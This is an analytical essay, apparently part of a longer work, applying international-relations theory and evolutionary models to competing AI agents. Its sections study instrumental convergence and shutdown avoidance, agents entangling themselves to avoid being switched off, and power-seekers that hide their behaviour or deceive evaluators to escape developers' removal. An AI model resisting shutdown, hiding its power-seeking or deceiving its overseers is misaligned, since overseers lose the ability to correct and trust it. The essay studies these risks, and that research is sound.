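Mearsheimer (1994) argues in *The False Promise of International Institutions* that institutions have very little influence on how states behave. Neorealists answer constructivists with his point that states' intentions are uncertain and can change, and add that misjudging them may be fatal.

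Dale Copeland argues in *The Constructivist Challenge to Structural Realism* (2000) that past dealings may explain why two states trust each other today, but that their leaders also have to think about the next decade. If identities can change, as constructivists insist, a friend can become an enemy, perhaps through a revolution or an election that has nothing to do with how its neighbours treated it. A hostile state also has good reason to act like a friendly one, so states may learn little from each other's gestures.

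Small risks add up over time. Suppose a government is 99 per cent confident that its neighbour will stay peaceful in any given year. If the risk stays the same and each year is independent of the others, the chance of fifty peaceful years is about 60 per cent.

Wendt replies to Mearsheimer that no knowledge is completely certain, and that the question is whether the doubt is large enough to justify assuming the worst. He thinks it would be crazy for Norway and Sweden to treat each other as enemies. Slenzok, who criticises Mearsheimer from an economic perspective, argues that the assumption of uncertainty is either untenable or too weak to support Mearsheimer's conclusions, depending on its interpretation. In the payoff example, restraint could also be the better choice without certainty, even when misplaced trust led to a very large loss.

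Wendt is more convincing about present intentions, but Copeland's point about the future is harder to answer. Norway can safely trust Sweden because it would probably notice a change in Swedish policy long before an attack. A state whose neighbour could turn hostile and strike within a week would have less reason to rely on a good record. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether states can detect a change of identity and respond before it harms them.

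Neorealists also doubt that shared norms guide conduct as much as they guide speech. Mearsheimer draws on Markus Fischer's *Feudal Europe, 800–1300* (1992), which found that medieval rulers spoke of a single Christian community while seizing land and forming alliances against one another, much as modern states do.

To win the argument, neorealists would have to find long-standing friends that began to compete for power when the balance between them shifted, before either changed its view of the other. Constructivists would have to find states that passed up gains they could safely have taken. Wendt argues that the United States does not conquer the Bahamas because it recognises Bahamian sovereignty. A neorealist can reply that the United States already dominates the region and would gain almost nothing. NATO is a better case. Wendt asked in 1992 whether the end of the Soviet threat would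 revive old fears among NATO members, and for the most part it did not. But American forces stayed in Europe, so neorealists can credit American power instead of a shared identity.

### Identity and norms among AI agents

Wendt, Copeland and Donnelly were writing about states, so applying their dispute to AI agents requires inference. The most obvious difference is that an AI agent already has an identity when it first meets another agent. That identity comes from its trained values, its system prompt and the human writing it learned from, which is full of bargaining, friendship and betrayal. A prompt that calls the other side "the competition" may lead the agent to see it as a rival before it has done anything.

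Whether interaction can change an agent depends largely on its memory. An agent that keeps no record of its dealings cannot build up trust or resentment toward its partners. If the scaffolding stores notes on each partner, the agent can go through something like the exchanges between ego and alter. Retraining on competitive feedback could have a more lasting effect, because it changes how the agent treats partners it has never met.

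Constructivists could be encouraged that people can deliberately train norms into AI agents. A developer might train a model to keep its promises and to leave alone any stock that its principal cannot use. Thousands of agents running on that model would then start with a shared norm, whereas European states took centuries to develop theirs. Agents with the same weights might also understand each other's actions well. An agent judges another's gesture partly by what it would mean by the same gesture, and this should be a better guide when the other agent is a copy. An independent body could also test a copy of each agent, together with its system prompt, and certify the results to trading partners.

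These advantages have limits. Two copies of a model may have opposite instructions, and a certificate covers only the situations that the testers tried. Friendship among agents could also harm everyone else. Friends in Wendt's sense unite against outsiders, so agents working for rival retailers might, if they came to see each other as friends, keep prices high at customers' expense.

Neorealists could reply that whoever can install a norm can usually remove it. Suppose all six retailers' agents refrain from hoarding, and then the retailer in last place rewrites its agent's system prompt to permit it. As in Copeland's example of a revolution in a neighbouring state, the agent's partners did nothing to cause the change. Unlike a revolution, the change is not visible from outside, so the other five retailers may find out only when the shelves are empty.

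Training a norm into a model's weights would make it harder to remove, but might protect it less than deep acceptance protects a norm among states. Wendt expects deeply accepted norms to last because a state would have to change how it sees itself to give them up. A retailer can abandon a norm without changing its agent, by replacing it with one built on a model that follows the norm less strictly, if anyone sells such a model.

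If the other five retailers notice quickly and refuse to deal with the hoarder, as Chassang's farmers could refuse partners who did not share, hoarding may cost more than it earns. If they notice late or cannot act together, each has a reason to rewrite its own prompt. A certificate that lapsed whenever someone changed the prompt or the weights would help, because a retailer could not then drop the norm and keep its reputation for following it. Shared norms are therefore most likely to survive competition where agents change slowly and their partners can see the changes.

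Even if constructivists are right, a developer may not be able to prevent power-seeking by training one model well. Wendt argues that a culture belongs to a group and can override its members' preferences, which is why a contented state still arms itself when surrounded by enemies. A restrained AI agent would face the same pressure if the agents around it cheated. Its restraint would be more likely to last if most of its partners were also restrained.

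An experiment could separate the two theories. Researchers would give one group of agents with memory a history of kept promises, and an otherwise identical group a history of broken ones. Both groups would then compete in the same market under the same rules. Wendt would expect the groups to keep behaving differently for a long time, while a neorealist would expect both to end up hoarding. Experiments that let agents communicate or punish each other test part of this. To test Copeland's objection as well, researchers would have to let the owners of losing agents secretly rewrite the agents' instructions between rounds.

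## Whether power is useful to agents with any goals

Money, information and staying in operation help with almost any task, so an agent that chooses good means to its ends has some reason to want them, whatever those ends are. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates this with a robot that cares only about fetching coffee. It has a reason to survive because it cannot fetch coffee if it is dead. This argument, known as instrumental convergence, would apply even to an agent that was alone in the world, whereas neorealists and constructivists both explain the pursuit of power by how actors deal with one another.

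The argument that power is useful to agents with any goals is about rational choice, and it doesn't depend on rivals or selection. If it is correct, agents have a reason to seek power before they start competing, and competition only has to strengthen that reason. But the reason may be weak. Carlsmith claims only that, other things being equal, agents with faulty objectives will generally have incentives to gain power. He suggests thinking of power as the number of options open to an agent.

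### Why keeping options open usually pays

Suppose an agent can either shut down, which is outcome A, or keep running and then choose between outcomes B and C. We know nothing about its goals except that it never ranks two outcomes equally. A comes first in only two of the six possible rankings, so the agent keeps running under the other four.

The same result follows from swapping values. If an agent likes A best, swapping the values it gives to A and B produces an agent that goes right, and swapping those it gives to A and C produces another. Each set of goals that favours shutdown therefore corresponds to two that favour carrying on.

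Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, proved a general version of this for agents that move between a finite number of states and collect a reward in each. They measure the power of a state *s* by how well a perfectly rational agent could do from there, averaged over possible goals:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, *V*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can get from *s* onwards, and E is the average over goals. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward the agent already has, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. At the fork, if the value of each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1, going left is worth 1/2 on average and going right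 is worth 2/3.

Turner and colleagues showed that one state has more power than another, in a statistical sense, if the futures available from it include a relabelled copy of those available from the other. At least as many ways of reassigning the rewards then favour the first state as favour the second. They also conjectured that agents that plan far ahead would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, which is much closer to the structural claim than anything they proved.

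### Trained agents and shutdown

Developers don't choose an agent's goals at random, so a theorem about most possible goals need not apply to the agents they train. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to address this by counting only goals that fit an agent's behaviour in training. One of their examples is CoinRun, a video game in which developers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. The agent's behaviour fitted two goals, reaching the coin and reaching the end. When the coin was somewhere else after training, the agent ran past it to the end.

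Krakovna and Kramar then imagine a trained agent in an unfamiliar situation where it can shut down or carry on. If a goal that fits its training makes shutdown the best choice, shutdown must be worth more under that goal than any state the agent could keep returning to. Swapping the value of shutdown with the value of one of those states creates a new goal, which fits the training just as well because neither state came up in training. An agent with this new goal will carry on, because it can collect the higher reward repeatedly. If there are *n* such states, there are at least *n* goals that favour carrying on for each one that favours shutdown. At least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals that fit the training therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is 90 per cent if there are nine states.

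The proof depends on several simplifying assumptions, which Krakovna and Kramar list:

- The agent learns a goal in training, and that goal is a random draw from those that fit.
- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- No reward is negative.
- The agent gives enough weight to the future.
- It cannot get back from the new situation to any state it met in training.

The random draw of goals is the hardest assumption to accept, because a model trained on thousands of examples of obedience is presumably more likely to learn obedience than an arbitrary goal that fits the same examples. The last assumption also excludes most commercial work, since an agent that meets a new supplier still deals with familiar contracts and invoices. Developers can also include shutdown in the training. The result is best read as a warning about goals that training leaves open, and it does not estimate how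 many real agents would resist shutdown.

### When options cannot be ranked by power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney looks for a version of the thesis that doesn't depend on how developers train agents. Tarsney compares situations by the lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) that an agent could bring about in them. If one situation offers every lottery that another does and some more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to pick it. If the larger set of lotteries extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, as extra money or computing power might roughly allow, the agent is almost certain to pick the situation that offers it, and would even take a small risk to get there.

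However, real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others. Suppose an agent has two options, and there are four possible outcomes. The first option lets it rule out any one outcome, which leaves the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. The second option lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, which leaves the others at 1/6 each. The table shows each option's best expected value for two agents with different goals.

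| The agent's goals | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Suppose agents must choose between protection against one bad outcome and a better chance of one good outcome. An agent that is easy to please wants the protection, while one that is hard to please wants the better chance. Ranking the two options by power therefore can't predict both choices. Tarsney uses a case like this to prove that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will probably choose.

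People who measure power face the same problem. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) avoids assuming that some goals are likelier than others. It defines a person's power by the results they could guarantee for each possible goal, however an AI adviser chose its messages. One situation then gives more power than another only if it is at least as good for every goal, so many pairs of situations can't be ranked. Different measures can also favour different actions. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) compares a measure of how much someone's actions can affect future states with a measure of how likely they are to reach their goals. An assistant that maximised the first might give its user broad control over things that don't matter to them, rather than an interface that would let them achieve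 anything they might want.

Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost any goal. It predicts less in a world with many powerful actors, where none has a realistic chance of gaining that much power and seeking it is risky. This counts against the structural claim, because a competitive market has many powerful actors.

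The best reply to Tarsney is that we know a lot about the goals of commercial agents. A retailer's purchasing agent is supposed to make money, and cash and supply contracts help with that. This is a reasonable basis for prediction, but the argument then depends on the task the principal assigned, so it no longer covers all possible goals.

### Useful is not the same as pursued

David Thorstad, also a philosopher, argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that people often conflate three claims: that power would help agents achieve many different goals, that many agents would therefore pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad accepts that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Only the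 third claim would support the usual argument for an AI catastrophe, and Thorstad concludes that none of the leading defences of that claim succeeds.

Among the formal defences, he criticises the theorem by Turner and colleagues. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which an agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that entering it is the best choice for most goals. A defender could accept this, but then adding a Dreamland would be an easy way to make agents harmless. Alternatively, the defender could say that a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same. That is more plausible, but then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

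Thorstad also doubts that an agent's goals could easily have been different. Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the values they place on these actions would rank a crime first, but a decent person is still unlikely to commit one, because their upbringing didn't give them those values at random. Thorstad thinks that reasonably good training won't give a capable AI its values at random either.

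He supports this with an exchange in which he told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as fast as possible. GPT-4o refused to consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research. This is some evidence that language models don't interpret instructions as crudely as older examples suggest. But a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do in a long task with real permissions. In the SysAdmin tests, several models took access they didn't need.

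A defender of instrumental convergence can reply that training against power-seeking may not work as intended. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo et al., 2022) points out that power often leads to results that developers reward. Penalising visible power-seeking could therefore teach a model to seek power discreetly, or where nobody is monitoring it closely. The paper also cites an experiment in which language models fine-tuned to maximise their score in a game took the most power-seeking actions. These points make Thorstad's comparison with a decent upbringing less reassuring, although they do not establish that training often fails in this way.

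The structural claim also requires less than the argument Thorstad attacks. The second of his three claims would be enough, because an agent that ties up a supplier's stock has sought power even if humanity is in no danger. Still, his bank example counts against inferring the second claim directly from the first. If training gives an agent values that outweigh the usefulness of power, the agent will seek power only if something else overcomes those values.

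### What rivals add

An agent can gain power without taking it from anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who defer to each other so much that any of them could get whatever toppings they asked for, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Once they want different toppings and stop deferring, one person can be sure of getting mushrooms only if the others can't prevent it.

Jacob Stavrianos, working with Turner, studied the extreme case in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total. Suppose a win at chess is worth 1 and a loss 0. Two beginners can each have the power to win, because perfect play would beat either of them, so their powers add up to 2. As they improve, they make fewer mistakes for the other to exploit, and the sum falls towards 1. Stavrianos proved that the sum of the players' powers reaches its minimum exactly when each is playing a best response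 to the others. More capable agents might therefore find power scarcer even if their goals stayed the same. But most markets are less extreme, because both sides can gain from a trade.

Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, measured power in a simulated maze with two agents whose goals were unrelated. The first agent, representing a human, learned to act in a world where nothing adapted to it. The second, representing a powerful AI, learned to act while the first agent's behavior stayed fixed. They then calculated both agents' power for every pair of positions. A negative correlation between the two meant that positions good for one agent tended to be bad for the other.

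| | Agents can share a cell | Agents block each other |
|---|---|---|
| Short planning horizon | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Long planning horizon | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations were negative, even though neither agent wanted to harm the other. Blocking reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents, because both lost options when they stood next to each other and so both did better apart. It increased the conflict between far-sighted agents. The AI had the most power when it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor. This advantage appeared fairly abruptly once the AI gave enough weight to the future. On a smaller nine-cell grid, a correlation of about 0.2 between the agents' goals was enough to reduce the average conflict to zero.

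These experiments show that agents with unrelated goals can come into conflict over useful positions. They don't show that competition makes agents more inclined to seek power, since the correlations describe positions and the AI always had the advantage of learning second. They also suggest that a market's rules could matter as much as the number of rivals. For example, a purchasing agent that can sign exclusive contracts is in a similar position to the AI at the mouth of the corridor.

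An agent that works for a principal can disempower other people without gathering power for itself. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) analyses an assistant that helps a user at a bystander's expense. If the assistant chooses such trade-offs more often than a reference assistant would, the bystander loses power overall unless the assistant's other effects make up for it. This loss would not show up in a measure of the assistant's own resources.

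### Whether different values can share one strategy

Competition might make agents behave alike without making them want the same things. Imagine two civilisations colonising space. One wants only to spread, while the other wants to fill the stars with happy lives. The second can expand at nearly full speed and wait to create happy lives until it has reached the most distant galaxies it can. Its probes would have to carry extra instructions, but these might slow them by only one part in a trillion, so it could end up with almost half the territory.

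In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano develops a similar idea for a world in which humans control 99 per cent of resources and an AI with different values controls 1 per cent. For any strategy the AI could use to gain influence, a group of humans with the same resources could use a matching one and decide later what to do with the influence. If 99 such groups did so, humans would keep about 99 per cent of the influence. On this view, competition can push everyone towards gathering resources without changing their values. That would support the claim that power-seeking doesn't depend on an agent's values, but not the fear that competition must eliminate good values.

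Christiano regards the strategy-stealing assumption as a useful approximation and lists eleven ways it could fail. The most important is that people may not know how to build capable AI that shares their values. It could also fail if some threats are ones only a reckless minority would make, or if people are easy to manipulate. Humans also want things in the present, and if they invested only a tenth of their resources in long-run influence while the AI invested everything, the AI's share of that influence could rise from 1 per cent to roughly 10 per cent.

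In the comments on Christiano's article, Wei Dai objects that respecting a user's present wishes can conflict with succeeding in the long run. An AI that goes along with its user's mistakes will do worse than one that plans more competently for the same ends. Obedience could therefore be a disadvantage in competition even when nothing is wrong with the agent's goals.

The space example also depends on the race having an end. The expansion of the universe limits how many galaxies anyone can reach, so the second civilisation can eventually act on its values. Retailers, however, compete every quarter, and an agent that waited for the competition to end before acting on its values might never stop gathering resources.

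### Goals and prohibitions

An agent can put off pursuing a goal while it gathers resources, but it has to obey a prohibition the whole time. Suppose one purchasing agent wants to give part of its profits to charity, and another has learned never to order more than its store can sell. The charitable agent can hoard stock now and give more money away later, but the other would break its rule by hoarding. Christiano recognises that agents with scruples about how they acquire resources could fall behind an unscrupulous one, unless the majority agreed to stop it. He expects the effect to be small but isn't confident.

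Developers try to train both goals and prohibitions into their models, and instrumental convergence applies much better to goals. Tarsney notes that if an agent might have an arbitrarily strong aversion to power-seeking, there is no situation in which we can be certain it will choose more power. Tarsney adds that if we know nothing about an agent, it is as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it, so agents might still favour power on balance. But this doesn't apply to a developer who has trained the aversion into a model, because that developer does know something about the agent.

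Competition can overcome an agent's weak aversion to seeking power by raising the stakes, but it can't overcome an absolute prohibition. Suppose that hoarding would add 10 to a retailer's profit and that its agent treats hoarding as a cost of 20. The agent holds back. Now suppose a rival threatens to take a contract worth 200, and hoarding would raise the chance of keeping it from 60 to 90 per cent. Hoarding is now worth 70 (the original 10 plus 30 per cent of 200), so the same agent hoards. An agent with an absolute prohibition would hold back in both cases, and competition could lead to power-seeking only if someone retrained or replaced that agent.

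## Evolutionary models of when selection outruns training

Power-seeking agents can take over a market even if no individual agent becomes power-seeking, because owners can replace agents that don't seek power with ones that do. How common power-seeking becomes depends on whether replacement spreads it faster than developers can train it out or remove it. Biologists developed the mathematics of this process for genes, but most of it applies to anything that varies and gets copied.

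### What selection needs

Richard Lewontin, whose conditions modern states meet poorly, set them out in *The Units of Selection* (1970). Natural selection requires:

1. Variation: the members of a population differ.
2. Heredity: successors resemble the members they come from.
3. Differential fitness: some variants leave more successors than others.

AI systems can meet these conditions at several levels.

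| | Variation | Heredity | Differential fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Developers use different data and fine-tuning | A new model starts from an older one's weights, or from the same data and methods | Firms license some models widely and ignore others |
| System prompts | Firms write different goals and rules | Firms copy a prompt and edit it | Firms keep the prompts that earn most |
| Agent products | Vendors combine models, prompts, tools and permissions differently | Vendors release new versions and imitate popular rivals | Customers renew some contracts and cancel others |

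A firm can edit a prompt several times a day, so prompts can evolve much faster than models. Heredity doesn't require exact copying. Hendrycks (2023) points out in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that developers who train a model from scratch still reuse the designs, data and training environments that worked last time. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want risk assessments to look for these ingredients of evolution in the whole system around a model. This seems right, because the same model might run unchanged in a hospital for years while a trading firm rewrote its prompt every night.

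Meeting the conditions makes evolution possible, but it doesn't tell us whether power-seeking will spread. For that we need an equation due to George Price, which the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives before adapting evolutionary theory to AIs that design their own successors:

change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E[*w*(*z*′ − *z*)]

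Here *z* is how much of some trait an agent has, *w* is its number of successors relative to the population average, and *z*′ is the average amount of the trait among those successors. The covariance is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more successors. The other term, an average over the population, measures how much successors differ in the trait from the agents they came from.

Among the six retailers' agents, *z* is 1 for the one that hoards and 0 for the others. The hoarder leaves two successors, the agent that earned least leaves none, and the other four leave one each. The covariance is 1/6, so the share of hoarders rises from one in six to two in six. If owners also rewrite prompts and half of the hoarder's successors stop hoarding, the last term is −1/6 and the share doesn't change. Selection outruns training when the covariance is larger than the size of the last term.

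### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an agent's own information, often at others' expense, whatever the agent intends. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat it and become the fluke's next host. The fluke has no malice towards the ant. The argument that AI agents will become selfish in this sense goes roughly as follows:

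1. AI agents will vary, resemble earlier agents and spread at different rates.
2. Competition between companies and between countries will weaken human control over which agents spread, so natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development.
3. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour except in special circumstances.
4. Relations between AIs and humans do not provide those circumstances.
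5. The most influential AI agents will therefore probably be selfish.

Few people dispute that AI agents vary and that some spread more than others, but it is much less clear that people will lose control over which ones spread. Hendrycks cites the history of AI, in which programs with explicit rules, such as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, gave way to systems that learn for themselves and are harder to understand. This shows that competition can favour performance over transparency, but opaque systems are not necessarily selfish. Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that AI development is closer to domestication, in which humans control which variants are reproduced. Hendrycks accepts that unprecedented coordination could prevent natural selection from taking hold, but in later lecture slides calls some misalignment inevitable once it does (Hendrycks 2024).

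In this argument, power-seeking is a trait that could evolve repeatedly, as eyes did in animals. An agent with more influence and resources will be better at its job, so its owner is more likely to keep it. It might also pressure its user into keeping it. Hendrycks compares an AI that is easy to switch off with one so entangled in a company's daily work that switching it off would be inconvenient. The entangled one is more likely to survive, even if neither cares about surviving.

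An agent that must never break the law has fewer options than one that must only avoid getting caught, so Hendrycks expects the less scrupulous agent to do better in general. But this assumes that customers and trading partners treat the two agents alike. If they can tell which agent is law-abiding, they may offer it better terms.

### Why altruism might not extend to humans

Hendrycks examines whether the mechanisms thought to make many animals help one another would also lead AIs to help humans. One is reciprocity, which works if the other side can return the favour, either directly or by improving the helper's reputation. Humans can do this for now, but Hendrycks thinks AIs far more capable than humans would gain as little from cooperating with humans as humans gain from cooperating with ravens.

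Kin selection favours helping relatives because they are likely to carry the same genes. Under Hamilton's rule, a tendency to help spreads if *rb* > *c*, where *r* is relatedness, *b* is the benefit to the relative and *c* is the cost to the helper. Saving a human does nothing to copy an AI's weights or prompt, so *r* is close to zero. Group selection could favour groups whose members help each other, but a group of AIs would include humans only if humans made it more successful. Either process might make AIs generous towards one another and hostile towards people.

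Hendrycks also considers whether intelligent agents would work out that harming humans is wrong. This would require that reason can discover moral truths, that those truths are good for humans, and that agents act on them. He thinks it would be reckless to rely on all three being true, and puts more hope in good incentives, something like a conscience, and institutions that let cooperative agents band together against exploiters.

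These arguments are strongest for AIs that no longer need people. An agent that buys toasters for a retailer depends on humans for its computing power, its budget and its next contract, so reciprocity can still restrain it. Hamilton's rule may matter sooner for how agents treat each other. Suppose two rival retailers use copies of one model. A tendency to do favours for copies could spread if it gave that model an advantage over other models, even if one of the retailers lost a sale as a result. The tendency would give no advantage if every retailer already used the same model.

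In *Selfishness Is Not the Reason Evolutionary AI Is Dangerous* (2026), the philosophers Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao reject selfishness as the source of the danger. There is a good case for separating the two. Hendrycks says that an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly, but a definition that broad would include much useful software. An agent can spread its own information by being honest and cheap, and one that evolves to be careless can do serious harm without gaining from anyone's loss. The structural claim requires only that agents leave more successors when they take more than their tasks need, so it doesn't depend on selfishness either.

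### How much removal is enough

Suppose that power-seeking agents leave 1 + *s* successors for each one left by their rivals, and that developers remove a fraction *d* of the power-seekers in each generation, meaning each round of copying and replacement. The odds of power-seeking are the number of power-seekers divided by the number of other agents, and they change like this:

new odds = old odds × (1 + *s*)(1 − *d*)

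Power-seekers spread only if (1 + *s*)(1 − *d*) is greater than 1, where *s* is their advantage over other systems and *d* is the share of them that developers remove each generation. With an advantage of 5 per cent and a removal rate of 2 per cent, the ratio of power-seekers to other systems grows by 2.9 per cent per generation, and power-seekers go from 1 per cent of the population to half in about 161 generations. If developers remove 5 per cent instead, power-seekers decline, but so slowly that the ratio takes about 277 generations to halve.

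| Advantage *s* (per cent) | Removal rate that just stops the spread (per cent) | Generations from 1 per cent to half if *d* is 2 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | Never |
| 5 | 4.8 | 161 |
| 20 | 16.7 | 28 |
| 100 | 50 | 7 |

If firms replace agents every quarter, 161 generations take about 40 years. If they do it every night, they take less than six months.

Selection among the six retailers is much stronger than in most of these examples. When hoarders go from one agent in six to two in six, their odds rise from 1/5 to 2/4, a factor of 2.5. That makes *s* 150 per cent, so owners would need to remove 60 per cent of hoarders to cancel that quarter's gain.

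Chance also matters when a variant is rare. J. B. S. Haldane calculated in 1927 that the probability of a single new variant with a small advantage escaping early extinction is roughly twice that advantage. With a net advantage of 2.9 per cent, a lone power-seeker would survive this stage only about 6 per cent of the time. These low odds give little protection if firms keep producing new power-seekers by accident.

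The outcome also depends on whether developers delete power-seekers or retrain them. With *s* at 5 per cent and *d* at 2 per cent, power-seekers eventually make up nearly the whole population under deletion. If developers instead retrain the same 2 per cent as ordinary agents and keep them in use, power-seekers level off at 58 per cent, because the retrained agents compete with the remaining power-seekers.

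Training can also create power-seekers by mistake. Suppose that one in a thousand successors of ordinary agents turns out to be power-seeking and escapes that generation's checks. With *s* and *d* both at 5 per cent, which puts the removal rate barely above the threshold, power-seekers would settle at 40 per cent of the population instead of dying out. Raising *d* to 10 per cent would bring that down to about 2 per cent.

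### What sets the advantage

The advantage of power-seeking depends on what people look at when they choose agents and how strongly they respond to it. If retailers judge agents by quarterly earnings and copy only the top earner, a small benefit from hoarding can matter a great deal, but it will matter much less if earnings depend mostly on the weather. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside argue in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) that evolutionary pressure will be high if AIs adapt rapidly or competition is intense. In the model, intense competition can raise *s*, while rapid adaptation fits more generations into a year.

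The advantage could also be negative, in which case power-seekers would decline even if developers removed none of them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that people select AI for usefulness, which favours submissive and even sycophantic systems over domineering ones. Organisms evolved a drive to acquire resources because they had to compete for them, and on this view AI faces no comparable pressure. According to Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, customers want safe and friendly products, and companies hurry to correct chatbots that encourage suicide or try to break up marriages.

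This argument is convincing when the harm falls on the customer, but less so when it falls on someone else. A retailer wants its purchasing agent to obey it, and may be pleased when the agent leaves competitors short of stock. An agent can obey its principal fully and still take more than its task needs. Selecting agents that please their owners can also be unsafe, because such agents have an incentive to leave unwelcome facts out of their reports. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that there is a trade-off between an AI's usefulness and how easily people can control it. If they are right, customers who want the most useful agent may unintentionally favour agents that are harder to control.

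The sign of *s* can also change over time. Suppose hoarders gain 5 per cent on their rivals in each of nine quarters, then lose half their number in the tenth, when suppliers notice the hoarding and cut them off. Over the ten quarters they shrink by 22 per cent relative to everyone else, an average loss of about 2.5 per cent per quarter. In Harris's model, long-run success similarly depends on the geometric mean of a lineage's fitness over the generations, so one very bad generation can cancel many good ones. But an experimenter who stopped after nine quarters would conclude that selection favours hoarding. And if hoarders had driven their rivals out of business by then, suppliers might have no one else to sell to.

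### When power-seeking is hidden

Developers can remove only the power-seekers they find. Suppose 1 per cent of agents seek power, and a tenth of these do so discreetly. The open power-seekers have an advantage of 5 per cent, but developers remove 20 per cent of them in each generation. Discretion reduces this advantage to 3 per cent, but developers catch only 1 per cent of the discreet power-seekers in each generation. After ten generations, power-seekers have fallen from 1 per cent of the population to about 0.3 per cent, and the developers' policy appears to be working. But the discreet power-seekers' share has grown throughout, and it reaches half the population after about 354 generations.

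So removing open power-seekers more vigorously can leave the long-run outcome unchanged. The previous section raised the worry that penalties might teach a single model to hide its power-seeking. Selection could also make such concealment common in a population, even if no agent learns anything.

Harris proves a related result about deception. In the model, an AI's fitness is the sum of a contribution from real capability and a contribution from deceiving its evaluators. The two contributions vary independently, fitness has an upper limit, and every AI has at least a fixed minimum chance of producing a successor that will only ever copy itself. Under these assumptions, the average contributions from capability and deception both converge to the highest values the population can reach. Selection favors deception even among highly capable AIs, because an AI that is both capable and deceptive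 is fitter than one that is only capable.

The proof leaves out a lot, including any interaction between AIs. Deception might also make an AI less reliable at its job, which would break the assumption that deception and reliability vary independently. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria instead of human judgment, which could remove the reward for deceiving evaluators. This would do less about power-seeking, because earnings are a fairly objective criterion and the hoarding agent actually earns the most.

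Some failures escape detection just because they are rare. Müller and colleagues argue that developers will have to judge complex AIs by their observable behaviour, much as breeders judge animals, and that this limits how well they can test for rare catastrophes. If an agent seizes control of something in one task out of 10,000, a trial of 1,000 tasks has a 9.5 per cent chance of catching it. Removing every agent caught would be enough to stop a variant with a 5 per cent advantage from spreading, and a trial of about 490 tasks would just offset that advantage. But an agent that misbehaves so rarely can have an advantage that large only if those few occasions are very profitable, and more testing will not catch it if such occasions never arise in tests.

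### Traits that change together

Selection can increase power-seeking even when it brings no advantage of its own. This happens with correlated traits, which have a shared cause, so that selecting for one also changes the other. Animal and plant breeders predict the result of selecting for a single trait with the breeder's equation:

*R* = *h*²*S*

In the breeder's equation, *R* = *h*²*S*, *S* is the difference between the average of the parents that breeders choose and the average of the whole population. Heritability, *h*², is the share of the variation that parents pass on, and *R* is the resulting change in the next generation's average. Suppose retailers copy agents that earned £10,000 more than average. If half the variation in earnings comes from models and prompts and the other half from luck, the next generation will earn an average of £5,000 more than the current one, because copying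 an agent doesn't copy its luck.

With two traits, the responses depend on how the heritable parts vary together. Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold, in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters* (1983), showed how to separate direct selection on a trait from changes that come through its relationship with others. For earnings (trait 1) and hoarding (trait 2), the changes in one generation are:

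*R*₁ = *G*₁₁β₁ + *G*₁₂β₂

*R*₂ = *G*₁₂β₁ + *G*₂₂β₂

Each β is the strength of selection on one trait with the other held constant. *G*₁₁ and *G*₂₂ are the heritable variation in each trait, and *G*₁₂ measures how much the heritable parts of the two traits vary together. Suppose *G*₁₁ is 50, *G*₂₂ is 40, *G*₁₂ is 20 and β₁ is 0.1. If retailers look only at earnings, β₂ is zero, so earnings go up by 5 and hoarding goes up by 2, even though nobody selected for hoarding.

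Retailers who noticed the hoarding could start marking agents down for it. To keep hoarding constant, β₂ would have to be −0.05, and earnings would then rise by only 4 per generation. A retailer that didn't care about hoarding would raise its agents' earnings 25 per cent faster, which is one way competition could weaken a policy that every retailer would like to keep.

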